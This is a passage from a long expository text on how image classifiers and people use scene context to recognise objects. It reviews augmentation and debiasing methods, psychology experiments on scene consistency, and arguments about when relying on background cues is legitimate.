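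The gain on the generated scenes is much larger partly because there was more room for improvement. Those scenes contain up to four out-of-place objects, while an atypical COCO photograph may contain only one, often a mild mismatch. Some of the COCO gap may also come from objects that are small or hard to see, which pasting would not fix. The generated scenes suit a network trained on cut-outs better, because their captions specify uncluttered pictures with every object fully visible.

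The evaluation also risks being circular, because the 7,805 extra training scenes come from the same generator as the benchmark. These scenes can't explain most of the gain, since X-Paste reached a gap of −0.7 without them. X-Paste's pool does contain cut-outs from a smaller model in the generator's family, but Simple Copy-Paste uses only real cut-outs and still raised the atypical score from 67.5 to 87.1 per cent, a gain of 19.6 points compared with 28.0 for the full recipe. The full recipe also kept its small lead over X-Paste on scenes containing only categories absent from the extra training scenes.

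A stronger reason for caution is that the full recipe barely helped DINOv3 on other real photographs. On Objects365, with typical companions defined by that dataset's own statistics, it reduced the gap between typical and atypical scores only from 7.9 to 7.7 points and raised the atypical score from 32.2 to 32.3 per cent. Simple Copy-Paste did better, raising the typical score by 1.1 points and the atypical score by 1.5. The near-disappearance of the gap on generated scenes is therefore weak evidence of how the network will do on new photographs.

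For Co-DINO, the result depended on which pasting method the researchers started from. Simple Copy-Paste with the full recipe raised COCO mAP from 53.2 to 54.0 on typical photographs and from 44.0 to 45.5 on atypical ones. X-Paste with the recipe narrowed the gap from 9.2 points under standard training to 8.8, but it lowered both scores, to 52.1 and 43.3. On COCO it fails the test for the same reason as Mosaic, though by a much smaller margin.

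Pasting also helps less if the network can't change its features. When the researchers froze DINOv3 and trained only a new last layer, X-Paste with the sampling rule reduced the COCO gap from 8.6 to 5.9 points. Most of that reduction came from a 1.7-point drop in the typical score, while the atypical score rose by only 1.0. A gap of 6.0 points remained on the generated scenes, possibly because the frozen features already mix objects with the things that usually appear alongside them.

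### Separating skis from skiers inside the network

Singh and colleagues changed how the classifier learns without changing the training pictures. Both of their methods apply to the 20 most biased pairs, such as skis and people, and need only a list of the objects in each picture, not their locations.

Their overlap penalty uses class activation maps, which show how much each position in a picture contributes to a category's score. The map for skis multiplies the features at each position by the classifier's weights for "skis" and adds up the results. If the classifier relies on skiers to recognise skis, the map for skis will be high on the skier, where the map for "person" is high as well. For pictures that contain both, the researchers add this penalty to the loss:

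Σ M(skis) × M(person)

where M is a category's map and the sum runs over all positions. The classifier can reduce the penalty by relying on different parts of the picture for each category. It could also do so by moving the maps onto irrelevant pixels, so a further term penalises differences from the maps of an ordinary classifier.

Feature splitting divides the classifier's final list of features into two halves, o and s. The score for skis is

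w(o) · x(o) + w(s) · x(s)

where x stands for the features in each half and w for their weights. Most training pictures use both halves as usual. When a picture shows skis without a person, the program replaces x(s) with its average over the last ten batches of pictures and leaves w(s) unchanged. Only the first half can learn from that picture, so it has to represent skis in a way that works without a skier. Once training is over, the classifier uses both halves for every picture.

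Pictures of an object without its usual companion are rare, so the researchers multiply the loss on these pictures by the square root of the ratio of pictures with the companion to pictures without it. For skis, this weight is √(2,180 / 29), or about 8.7. The weight is always at least 3 in the COCO experiments.

The replication by Kim and colleagues gave similar results for most methods. The scores are mAP for the 20 biased categories:

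| Method | Without companion, original | Without companion, replication | With companion, original | With companion, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Overlap penalty | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Ten times the weight on objects without their companion | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Removing pictures that show both | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |

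Feature splitting has the best balance, gaining about 4 points when the companion is absent and losing 0.2 when it is present. The overlap penalty has a smaller gain and a larger loss. Singh and colleagues suggest that the area around the companion contains useful information, which the penalty discourages the classifier from using. Heavier weighting gains the most in the original study but loses about 5 points when the companion is present.

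Results vary widely between categories, which the average does not show. Feature splitting raised the score for skis without a person by 24.2 points, but the test set has only nine such pictures. On three UnRel categories, it raised the score from 42.0 to 52.1 in the original study and from 43.0 to 49.9 in the replication.

The replication also found feature splitting rather fragile. When the extra weight on rare pictures was removed, the method scored 23.6 on pictures without the companion, slightly below the standard classifier. The extra weight alone gave 24.0, so the method needs both parts. On DeepFashion, feature splitting with an even split recognised 12.2 per cent of clothing attributes when their usual companions were absent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the standard classifier. Making the first half a quarter larger lowered this to 4.0 per cent, and making it a quarter smaller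 lowered it to 4.6 per cent. On a collection of animal attributes, feature splitting lowered the score by 0.4 points with the companion and 0.3 points without it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that both methods reduce the bias but often lower performance on other categories. On COCO-Stuff, performance fell by 0.2 points or less for the 60 categories outside the biased list.

### Classifying the object alone

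A more direct approach is to remove the surroundings before classifying the picture. Rubinstein and colleagues did this on CounterAnimal with OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), which uses a segmentation program to cut out each object for the classifier and requires no retraining. On generated images with unusual backgrounds from the ImageNet-D collection, OCCAM scored 78.5 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on the whole picture.

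The method must still select the cut-out that shows the subject. One version bases this choice on how uncertain several classifiers are about each cut-out. Another picks the cut-out with the highest probability for the correct label. That label is unknown in real use, so Rubinstein and colleagues offer this version only as a way to check whether errors come from the cut-outs or from choosing among them.

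It can be very generous. Suppose a picture has five cut-outs, there are two possible labels, and the classifier guesses at random on each. The chance that at least one guess is correct is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent

Near-perfect scores from this version on a two-category test would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier recognises objects better without their backgrounds.

Poor outlines also lower the score. FT-Dinosaur is a network that learns to separate objects without labelled outlines. On the same ImageNet-D pictures, the best result with its masks was 71.5 per cent, below LLaVA's score on the whole picture. If the program misses the object or cuts off its distinctive part, a classifier that sees only the cut-out can't recover the missing information.

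Even with perfect outlines, removing the background can lower accuracy, because some objects are hard to identify alone. Janouskova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75 per cent of the pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong. In their own experiments, classifying only the object improved accuracy on ObjectNet and on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds but lowered it on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

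### Keeping the whole picture as a second opinion

Janouskova and colleagues therefore combine the two predictions. A detector proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score, w, for how much its contents look like a complete object of any kind. A classifier then gives its best answer for each box, with a confidence p. The program keeps the box with the highest w × p and compares it with the answer for the whole picture. It uses the box's answer if

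w(box) × p(box) > w(max) × p(whole)

where w(max) is the highest objectness score in the picture, and otherwise uses the answer for the whole picture.

In one example, CLIP labels a cropped car as a plug with 46 per cent confidence and the whole picture as a car with 80 per cent. In another, it correctly labels the crop as an apple with 99 per cent confidence but the whole picture as a tennis ball with 89 per cent. If the chosen box also has the highest objectness score, the weights cancel and the method selects the more confident answer, which is correct in both examples.

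The rule fails if the wrong answer has the higher confidence. It also favours the whole picture when the chosen box isn't the most object-like. If the apple's box had a score of 0.6 and another box had 0.9, the comparison would be 0.59 against 0.80, and the answer would be "tennis ball".

Janouskova and colleagues report that the combination recovers the accuracy lost on ordinary photographs, and sometimes more, while keeping the gains on unusual ones. It meets the criterion better than classifying the object alone, but it requires running a detector and classifying several crops for every picture.

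If the detector finds nothing, the program uses the whole picture and loses only the potential gain from cropping. A box around the wrong object is worse, because ImageNet photographs often show several things, and a clear crop of a secondary object can produce a confident answer that overrides a correct one. Boxes also keep some background in their corners, so the object-only prediction isn't entirely free of context.

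### Averaging the background away

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* changes the image encoder itself, so that it produces nearly the same output for an object on any background. The method relies on the study's finding, described earlier, that the outputs for an object and its background roughly add up. The researchers paste one bird onto K random backgrounds and average the encoder's outputs:

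average ≈ object part + average background part

The average background part is about the same for every bird, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The random variation around it shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The researchers then train the encoder to produce this average, which they call an anchor, when given the same bird on a new background.

The method was tested on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds and land birds appear against water or land. In the hardest version, every training picture pairs the bird with its matching background. A simple classifier trained on the new encoder's output still scored above 90 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A control encoder trained on the same pasted pictures with ordinary labels did worse, so the extra pictures alone don't explain the result.

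The anchors mattered as much as the random backgrounds. When the researchers replaced the anchors with one arbitrary target for each class, the encoder still scored 90.2 per cent on the worst group of artificial pictures, but only 11.7 per cent on real ones. It had learned to ignore the backgrounds but had lost much of its ability to recognise birds.

Testing on Waterbirds can't show how much accuracy this method loses in familiar settings. The test pictures are balanced across the four combinations of bird and background, so the background carries no information about the bird and an encoder loses no accuracy by ignoring it. In ordinary photographs, fast water can help identify a half-hidden water ouzel, and an encoder that discards the water would lose that clue.

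## How people use scene context

People also use an object's surroundings to recognise it, and psychologists were measuring this decades before anyone tested a deep network on ImageNet. The psychologists usually show each picture for a fraction of a second, because people recognise nearly everything when they have time to look. Much of the research concerns whether a fitting scene helps people see an object or only helps them guess what it is, and the same question arises for models.

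### A scene before the object

In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist S. E. Palmer showed 64 students line drawings of scenes, such as a kitchen, each followed by a drawing of a single object to name. Some objects fitted the scene and others didn't, and some appeared without a scene. A teaching guide from ShortCutsTV (2017) gives the results:

| Scene shown first | Example | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
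| Fitting | Kitchen, then a loaf | 83% |
| None | | 63% |
| Unfitting | Kitchen, then a drum | 49% |
| Unfitting, but the object resembles one that would fit | Kitchen, then a loaf-shaped mailbox | 40% |

Compared with no scene, a fitting scene raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. An unfitting scene lowered it by 14 points, or by 23 if the object looked like something that belonged there. These results are consistent with people seeing a mailbox in a kitchen as a loaf, but also with people seeing only a rounded box and inferring from the kitchen that it was probably a loaf.

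### Floating sofas and giant hydrants

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, placed the object inside the scene and varied which of five relations to its setting it violated. A fire hydrant violates support if it floats in the air, interposition if the building behind it shows through, probability if it stands in a kitchen, position if it sits on top of a mailbox in a street, and size if it is larger than a building.

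Ninety-six students each viewed 247 scenes. They read the name of an object, then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes to a second place. A dot then marked a position, and they said whether the named object had been there. They missed 24.9 per cent of the objects in normal relations to the scene and 45.0 per cent of those that violated at least one relation.

Misses alone can mislead, because a person who rarely says "yes" misses a lot. The researchers therefore also calculated a sensitivity score,

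d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where hits are the share of "yes" answers when the named object was there, and false alarms are the share when it wasn't. The function z converts each share to a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at 0. A person who says "yes" equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0. The average fell from 1.62 without violations to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three.

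Among single violations, a wrong size impaired performance the most (d′ of 0.61), while interposition did not impair it. This was unexpected, because a viewer can notice lines passing through a shape without knowing what the shape is, but has to recognise a hydrant to know that it is too big. Biederman and colleagues conclude that people work out how objects relate to one another while still identifying them.

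A violation affected only the object that was out of place. When a sofa floated above a street, the students found a normal hydrant on the pavement as easily as in a normal scene. By contrast, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that pasting an elephant into an image could change the labels object detectors gave to things the elephant didn't touch. The comparison is loose, because the students answered about one marked position and the detectors had to report everything. Biederman and colleagues suspect that ordinary objects would become harder to see if enough of the others were out of place.

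### Seeing better or guessing better

Biederman and colleagues considered whether people had said "no" whenever something looked odd. That bias would have made false alarms less common at positions with a violating object, but they were slightly more common there.

Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, identified a different kind of guessing. People read the object's name before they saw the scene, so if the name was "frying pan" and the scene was a kitchen, they may have been inclined to say "yes" even if they hadn't seen a pan. Biederman and colleagues recorded more false alarms for names that suited the scene, which shows this tendency, but they averaged the false alarms for suitable and unsuitable names when calculating d′.

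An invented example shows why the averaging matters:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′, separate false alarms | d′, averaged false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object fits the scene | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Object doesn't fit | 58% | 12% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

These people can detect both kinds of object equally well and are just more willing to say "yes" when the object fits the scene. Averaging the false alarm rates, which gives 21 per cent, makes them seem better at detecting objects that fit.

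When Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment with the original scoring, fitting objects again had the advantage, but it disappeared when they controlled for this bias. In another version, people saw the scene first and then chose between two objects. Either both objects fit the scene or neither did, so knowing the scene didn't help people choose. Fitting objects again had no advantage, and in one of the four experiments the objects that didn't fit did better. Hollingworth and Henderson proposed that people identify objects independently of the scene. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* explains that, on this view, people combine object and scene information only when they choose an answer.

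### Naming without options

Davenport (2005) argues in *Context in Object and Scene Perception* that the forced-choice test had its own problems. Whenever an object didn't fit its scene, that object was always the one tested, and the same objects and scenes appeared repeatedly. The two answer options also provide information, so someone who saw only a vaguely bird-like shape can choose "chicken" over "pig" without having recognised a chicken.

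Davenport and Mary Potter had avoided these problems in experiments published in 2004. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs, such as a sofa or a zebra in a living room, and showed each for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled picture to interrupt further processing. People then typed what they had seen, and nobody saw an object or background twice. Each experiment had 12 participants:

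| What people named | Fitting picture | Unfitting picture | Shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Background | 70% | 54% | 68% |

An unfitting object also made the background harder to name, so the effect runs in both directions. People named objects best when they appeared alone on white, whereas in Palmer's 1975 experiment people did better with a fitting scene than with no scene. A plain background gives the object a clear outline, which Palmer's objects always had. Whether a fitting scene counts as helping therefore depends partly on what it is compared with, and the same problem affects tests of networks on plain backgrounds.

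To correct for guessing, Davenport and Potter counted how often people named the object that would have fitted the scene, such as "sofa" for the zebra in the living room. For each such error, they subtracted one correct answer from the total for fitting pictures, but people made this error only once in 168 trials.

This correction accounts for guesses by people who saw only the living room, but not for guesses by someone who sees a white blob in an Arctic scene and reasons that it must be an igloo. If the object is actually a pig, the blob is the wrong colour and the person doesn't guess "igloo", so there is no false "igloo" response to subtract.

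Davenport later tested whether people were using the scene to guess the object by showing the two separately. Sixteen people saw an object on a mottled pattern and, separately, an empty scene, each for 80 milliseconds with half a second between them. Someone who had seen only a blob could still have used an Arctic landscape to guess what it was. People named 64 per cent of the objects when the scene fitted and 63 per cent when it didn't. Another 16 people saw the object inside the scene, and they named 65 per cent when it fitted and 57 per cent when it didn't. Davenport concludes that context affects perception itself, not just conscious guesses.

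The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weaker support than it seems. The second group showed the effect when the scene came before a meaningless pattern, but not when it came after. Palmer also found a large effect with scenes and objects shown separately. Davenport's participants had to name only the object, so they may have ignored the separate scene or forgotten it by the time they answered.

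### Where the dispute stands

The naming result seems solid. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, replicated it, then found it again with new pictures in which overlapping shapes and simple visual features couldn't explain the advantage. Davenport (2007) found that people also name an object more accurately beside a related object than beside an unrelated one, whether or not the background fits. The early results with line drawings are less secure, and Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that later researchers had difficulty replicating them.

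*Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports the opposite effect. In online experiments with 300 people, participants found it harder to discriminate objects that fit the scene, in a task designed to exclude bias, and were slower to notice changes to them. The researchers had predicted this from the theory that the brain responds less to what it expects. These results don't necessarily contradict the naming experiments, because people may need less evidence to name an expected object and also take in less of its detail.

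The same controls can be used with models. If the object and the background add separately to a network's scores, as described earlier for pasted objects, a farm raises the scores for both "pig" and "cow". If it raises them equally, it can't affect which of the two is higher, just as the scene couldn't help Hollingworth and Henderson's participants to choose. A researcher could therefore limit the comparison to categories that suit the background equally well. If accuracy still depended on the background, the background would be changing how the network represents the object, not only adding to the scores of categories that suit it.

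*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* found rough additivity in some models, which suggests that much of the background's effect on them resembles guessing from the scene.

### When the surroundings matter most

Davenport suggests that the scene works like a prior probability, meaning how likely an object is before anyone looks at it closely. For two candidates, such as a pig and a wolf, the calculation is

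odds after looking = odds from the scene × odds from the shape

The scene should matter most when the object is hard to see. Suppose pigs are 20 times as common as wolves on farms, and a blurred shape on a farm fits a wolf twice as well as a pig. The odds are then 20 × 1/2, or 10 to 1, that it is a pig. If a sharp view fits a wolf 1,000 times as well as a pig, the odds become 50 to 1 that it is a wolf.

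Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, found this for small objects. They used 2,259 COCO pictures with objects from 55 categories and ran ten online experiments with 80 people each. A box first showed where the object would be. The picture then appeared, usually for 200 milliseconds, and people typed a word to name the object.

When people saw only the contents of the box, they named 14.0 per cent of the smallest objects, which were about as wide as a little finger at arm's length. When they saw the whole picture, they named about 66 per cent, or 4.7 times as many. This was almost as high as the 67.0 per cent they named from the box alone when objects were eight times as wide. For these larger objects, accuracy was only 1.1 times as high with the whole picture.

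Moderately blurring everything except the object made no measurable difference to recognition, and only heavy blurring removed the benefit of the surroundings. Cutting the picture into four pieces and rearranging them didn't harm recognition either, but using 16 or 64 pieces did. When the researchers replaced the scene with a texture that had similar colours and patterns, people did slightly worse than with no surroundings at all. The benefit therefore seems to come from recognisable content near the object rather than from colour or texture.

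People found it harder to name objects pasted into an unfitting picture than objects with no surroundings. They did better with objects pasted into fitting pictures, so pasting alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

People recognized objects about equally well whether they saw the picture for 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds, probably because they could go on processing it after it vanished. When a scrambled pattern followed after 50 or 100 milliseconds, the surroundings helped less, but people recognized objects shown without surroundings just as well. A very short glimpse can thus make the surroundings less useful, even though it makes the object harder to see.

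Seeing a scene for 25 milliseconds was enough to help people recognize an object shown afterward without the scene. This is further reason to doubt that Davenport's result holds whenever scene and object appear separately.

### The same pictures for people and models

Zhang and colleagues gave the same tasks to their own model, CATNet, and to adapted versions of two others, DeepLab and YOLOv3. CATNet processes an enlarged crop of the object alongside the whole picture and combines them over several steps. The researchers trained it only on ordinary photographs. These are the average accuracies over all the conditions in each experiment:

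| What the experiment varied | People | CATNet | DeepLab | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size, with and without surroundings | 58% | 48% | 52% | 26% |
| Amount of surroundings | 58% | 48% | 45% | 25% |
| Blur of the surroundings | 47% | 42% | 37% | 13% |
| Blur of the object | 49% | 39% | 42% | 14% |
| Texture instead of surroundings | 39% | 34% | 31% | 13% |
| Scrambled surroundings | 48% | 41% | 38% | 13% |
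| Fitting or unfitting surroundings | 43% | 44% | 39% | 19% |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the later experiments left out the largest objects. People did best in every row except the last, where CATNet was one point ahead. All the models did worse than people on small objects in every experiment.

Seeing the surroundings of the smallest objects made people 4.7 times as accurate, but CATNet only 2.5 times. Otherwise, CATNet's accuracy varied across conditions much as people's did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. Establishing whether it failed on the same pictures as people would still require a picture-by-picture comparison like that of Ollikka and colleagues.

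Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, used 3D software to violate some of the relations that Biederman and colleagues had studied. Their 15,773 test images show 36 kinds of household object in simulated apartments:

| Condition | Images |
|---|---|
| Object in its usual place | 2,309 |
| Surroundings replaced by grey or random noise | 2,309 |
| Object lifted 25 centimetres into the air | 2,934 |
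| Object in an unlikely place, such as a microwave in a bathroom | 1,453 |
| Object in an unlikely place and in the air | 910 |
| Object enlarged to two, three or four times its size | 5,858 |

Rendering avoids the rough edges of cut-outs and lets researchers change one relation at a time. Results from the size condition are still hard to interpret, because a mug four times as large is implausible but also easier to see. Biederman and colleagues instead kept objects at roughly the same size on the screen and made them look too large or too small for the scene.

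Bomatter and colleagues tested 400 people per experiment, again with 200-millisecond views and typed answers. Their model, CRTNet, makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings. It averages them as

p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object with surroundings)

where p is its confidence in the first prediction. Suppose a floating mug gets a probability of 0.9 for "mug" on its own and 0.3 with its surroundings. If p is 0.8, the average is 0.78, but if p is 0.2, it is 0.42. Janouskova and colleagues' method similarly combines two predictions, but it chooses one of them instead of averaging.

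Bomatter and colleagues report that CRTNet reached human-level performance and handled unusual contexts better than the other models they tested, including CATNet and a version of Faster R-CNN.

### What a fair comparison needs

The answer options in both studies favoured the models. People could type any word, while the models chose from 55 categories in the first study and 16 for the simulated apartments. This helped the models mainly by excluding most wrong answers. A person may call a blurred mug a jar, but a model can't if "jar" isn't on its list. Luck hardly matters with 55 categories, because random guessing is right less than 2 per cent of the time.

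The models had also trained on photographs from COCO, the source of Zhang and colleagues' test pictures. People have the advantage of handling mugs and seeing them from every side. In the simulated apartments, models trained on photographs were tested on computer graphics, a change people may adapt to more easily.

Viewing time is harder to match between people and models. Most image networks make a single pass, so they do the same computation however long the picture is shown. CATNet runs in steps, and Zhang and colleagues treated each step as 25 milliseconds, but no independent evidence establishes that rate.

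People also recognize objects less accurately when the scene doesn't fit. When Davenport and Potter showed pictures for 80 milliseconds, participants' accuracy fell 14 points, about as much as the 14.3-point background gap of the ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on nine classes. The pictures and tasks differ too much to say which loss is larger. People have a clear advantage in other conditions. In Gairola and colleagues' check of generated scenes, for example, unlikely co-occurring objects hardly affected people but greatly lowered the network's accuracy.

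More time to look probably explains some of that advantage, as it did for rotated objects in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment. The studies of scene context don't test this directly, because their main experiments never showed people an unfitting scene for longer than 200 milliseconds. A direct test would need to show unfitting pictures briefly to one group of people, and the same pictures without a time limit to another group who hadn't seen them before.

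People and networks also seem to make different errors. Davenport and Potter's participants hardly ever named the object that would have suited the scene. More often, they left the answer blank, gave a vague one or named something that looked similar. Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading backgrounds and showed that these can make many networks choose the category the background suggests. However, an ordinary classifier has to name something, while a person can type a question mark. Some of the difference might disappear if networks could also give no answer, or if people had to choose from a list.

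## When using context is legitimate

A birdwatcher who names a half-hidden bird from the fast stream around it is using good sense, but many researchers would call the same behaviour in a network a shortcut. People rely on scenes too, so the complaint can't simply be that networks use context. The usual argument has three steps:

1. The label names the object.
2. The background is not part of the object.
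3. A model that uses the background therefore gives its answer for the wrong reason.

The first step is questionable because it depends on the dataset's list of labels. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss an ImageNet picture labeled "tench", a kind of fish, in which an angler poses with the catch. The fish counts as the object only because ImageNet has a category for tench and none for anglers. The second step is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because something that isn't part of an object can still be good evidence of it, as footprints are of a fox.

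The objection to relying on context is stronger when the purpose is to measure an ability. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, although they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly. Smell would have been good enough if the researchers had only wanted the rats to reach the end of the maze, but the rats' correct choices were not evidence about their eyesight. An ImageNet score is similarly misleading as a measure of object recognition if much of it comes from recognising backgrounds.

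The argument for using context is that it is evidence, and the best predictor uses all the evidence. Bersch and colleagues found that putting objects on plain backgrounds lowered networks' accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs. Some of that loss may come from the plain background itself. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports that removing context from an image search lost far more correct matches than it gained, and that the searches that lost their match tended to return other objects on plain backgrounds.

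The defence also has a gap. A predictor that is best on the training data may not be best where people use it.

### Two cues that disagree

Suppose a model has to choose between two equally common animals. The object cue is right 80 per cent of the time and the context cue 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 training pictures, both cues will be right in 72, only the context in 18, only the object in 8, and neither in 2. When the cues disagree, the context is right in 18 cases out of 26, so the best rule follows the context. When they agree, the rule gives their shared answer. The best rule therefore always gives the context's answer and is right 90 per cent of the time.

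Suppose the context cue is right a share q of the time when the model is in use. The rule scores q, while the object cue alone still scores 80 per cent, so using context improves accuracy only when q is above 80 per cent. At 85 per cent the rule is still more accurate than the object cue, even though the context has become less reliable. At 50 per cent it is 30 points less accurate. Those who criticise the use of context and those who defend it are therefore each right for part of the range, and accuracy on the training data doesn't show which part applies.

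*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, in which a network had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. A digit's shape gave the right label only 75 per cent of the time, because the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Its colour gave the right label 80 per cent of the time in one training set and 90 per cent in another, but only 10 per cent in the test set. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 87.4 per cent in training to 17.1 per cent in the test, while a network that saw only grey digits scored 73.5 per cent in training and 73.0 per cent in the test.

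On more realistic pictures, context helps in some cases and hurts in others. Janouskova and colleagues compared a network given whole pictures with one trained and tested on crops of the object. On photographs of fungi, the whole-picture network scored 47.6 per cent and the crop network 45.0. On generated pictures of dog breeds whose backgrounds changed between training and test, the whole-picture network scored 37.9 per cent and the crop network 94.3. Fungi often grow in particular surroundings, which would explain why the whole picture helps, but the crops were also cruder for fungi than for dogs.

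### When the evidence varies in strength

A real object cue isn't equally good in every picture. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives the best way to combine two graded cues whose errors are independent within each class:

log-odds from both = log-odds from the object + log-odds from the context − log-odds before seeing either

If the classes are equally common, the last term is zero, and the formula amounts to multiplying the odds, as in the earlier example of a pig and a wolf on a farm. A clear view of the object can outweigh a misleading scene, but a blurred view usually can't.

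This changes the break-even point considerably. Suppose that the object is clear in 60 per cent of pictures, where the object cue is always right, and hopelessly blurred in the rest, where it is right half the time. Its average is still 80 per cent. A model that follows the object when it is clear and the context when it isn't will score

0.6 + 0.4q

provided the context is equally reliable in both kinds of picture. With q at 90 per cent, that is 96 per cent. The model beats the object cue alone as long as q is above 50 per cent, not 80. Even if q falls to 10 per cent, it scores 64 per cent, where the cruder rule would score 10. Most of the harm in the first example thus came from throwing away good object evidence.

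But the model has to identify which pictures are clear, which is hard in practice. Janouskova and colleagues weighted the two predictions by confidence. This method scored 83.0 per cent on the dogs, 11 points lower than using the crops alone, and 48.2 per cent on the fungi, slightly better than either prediction alone.

It would also help to know q. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows that a model can estimate it from new pictures without labels, if it has an object cue of known, stable accuracy. In the two-cue example, the cues agree on a share of the pictures

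a = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), so q = (a − 0.2) / 0.6

If the stable cue and the context agree on 74 per cent of the new pictures, the context is still right 90 per cent of the time. If they agree on 26 per cent, the context is right only 10 per cent of the time, and the model should do the opposite of what it suggests. One simulation used a stable cue that was right 75 per cent of the time and an unstable cue that was right 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary training scored 9.9 per cent, a method that used only the stable cue scored 74.9 per cent, and the adapted model scored 89.2 per cent.

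The gains on real pictures were smaller. Adapting to the new pictures added 2 to 3 points on four kinds of image, and on a collection of medical images the method did about as well as competing methods. The calculation above can also be wrong if the errors aren't independent, as when fog hides both the animal and the scenery.

### Stability across settings

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. To find such correlations, they divide the training data into groups called environments, such as countries or camera locations. Their method favours features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In the digit example, it favours shape, which is right 75 per cent of the time in both training sets, over colour, whose accuracy varies between them. A network trained this way scored 70.8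 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test. The test score was far better than that from ordinary training, but lower than that of a network trained only on grey digits.

This criterion works well for cases like a camera trap moved to a new site, because comparing several sites could reveal a cue, such as the rock face, that appears with coyotes at only one of them.

But the criterion can reject useful cues. A context cue that is right 95 per cent of the time in one forest and 85 per cent in another is unstable, yet in both it is more accurate than an object cue that is right 80 per cent of the time. Discarding the context cue makes sense mainly as protection against a forest where it would be less accurate, and Arjovsky and colleagues do aim to minimise the largest error over all the settings they consider possible. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) takes the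 idea further by treating each picture as its own environment. If only 80 per cent of cows appear with grass, grass can't be a defining feature of a cow. However, a few pictures wrongly labelled "cow" could then rule out the cow's own features as well.

Testing cues for stability across training environments can also let bad ones through. If 90 per cent of the cows stood on grass at every training site, grass would count as a stable cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines when a set of training environments is enough to find features that stay reliable elsewhere. No set could cover every case. Bell and Wang point out that any correlation fails in some possible dataset, so requiring cues to "generalise" means little without specifying the settings in which they must hold.

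Relying on background can cause errors even when the camera never moves. If a wildlife camera pointed at a rock face records mostly coyotes for years, a model may learn to associate the rock face with coyotes. When bobcats first appear there, the model could label them "coyote" and miss the kind of change the biologists may have installed the camera to detect.

### Causes

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Bright nights don't cause large tides, but a model that predicts tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. A cue can therefore be spurious in the strict sense and still be useful.

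In photographs, it isn't clear whether the cues to an object's identity are causes or effects. For example, if a fungus grows only on dead beech, the beech trunk helps cause the fungus to be there, while the colour of its cap is an effect of its species. A rule that allowed models to use only causes would therefore permit the trunk and exclude the cap colour.

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imagined dialogue between two students, one of whom argues that labelling photographs is a causal process, because annotators look at the pixels and produce the label. On that view, the background can also help cause the label, as when annotators call a distant figure a man because of the snowboard. The causal criterion helps us reason about what would happen if something changed, but it doesn't restrict the causes of the label to the object itself.

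*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a more useful distinction, though for text, between features that are irrelevant to the label and features that the label depends on. It notes that researchers call both kinds spurious. The beech trunk is relevant to the species, unlike the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs.

### What the task asks for

Using context is legitimate when a task calls for the most probable label, even if the object's own pixels can't confirm it. For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs can reasonably tag a blurred object on a desk as a keyboard. The blurred pixels aren't enough to identify the object, so the program must either guess from the desk or give no answer. The desk may be as informative as the blurred pixels, since Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that people looking at low-resolution images did about as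 well with only the context as with only the object's appearance. Oliva and Torralba (2007) add that context should help more when an object is strongly associated with its scene, as keyboards are with desks.

The same guess is useless to a guard checking the desk for something that shouldn't be there. Both users want to know what the object is, and neither can be certain, but the guard cares most about the rare cases in which the desk is misleading.

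When a fungus is growing on a beech trunk, a model can use the trunk as evidence to help a walker who wants the fungus's name. This would be a problem for a biologist studying which trees the species grows on, because a model that inferred the species from the tree would tend to reproduce the tree associations in its training data. The cue is equally accurate in both cases, but the biologist needs an identification that doesn't depend on the tree.

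### Overriding a clear view

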